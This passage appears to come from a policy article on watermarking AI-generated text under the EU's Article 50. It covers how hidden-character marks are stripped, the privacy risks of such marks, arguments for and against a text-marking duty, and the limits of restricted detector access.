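Reading the hidden message is harder than noticing it, but an attacker can remove it without doing either. A short program can delete zero-width characters and replace unusual spaces or letters with ordinary ones, leaving the visible text unchanged. Retyping the text or scanning a printed page also removes the mark, even if nobody intends to. Hidden characters are therefore more like metadata than a robust watermark. They also create a privacy risk because they can hold a lot of data. For example, a company could put a different identifier in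 each employee's copy of a memo and trace a leak to the person who pasted it.

### Whether text should be under the same duty

One argument for including text in the law is that AI-written text, like AI-made pictures, can be used for the fraud, impersonation and large-scale manipulation the law is meant to prevent. Leaving text out would also give companies little reason to mark it. The European duty has already led OpenAI and Anthropic to introduce text marks. Marking text also seems to have little direct effect on users, judging by Google's live trial.

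Opponents can point out that text marks mostly catch people who aren't trying to hide anything. Anyone else can paraphrase the text or use a model without a mark. A false positive can harm a student or job applicant who wrote every word. Images and text also differ in that a realistic fake photograph appears to record an event, whereas readers often judge a text by who published it.

EU law has separate rules on visible labels, where the strength of a hidden mark is irrelevant, and these are lighter for text than for deepfakes. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes generally have to disclose that the content is artificial. For text, the duty covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility.

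The risk of false accusations is a stronger argument against relying on text detectors than against marking text. A mark can still help a platform study a network of accounts or an AI company filter its training data, because both can combine evidence from many texts. Limiting access to the detector reduces the risk to individuals, as the code intends. But it also prevents ordinary readers, whom Article 50(2) is supposed to help, from checking suspicious text, although they can check suspicious pictures.
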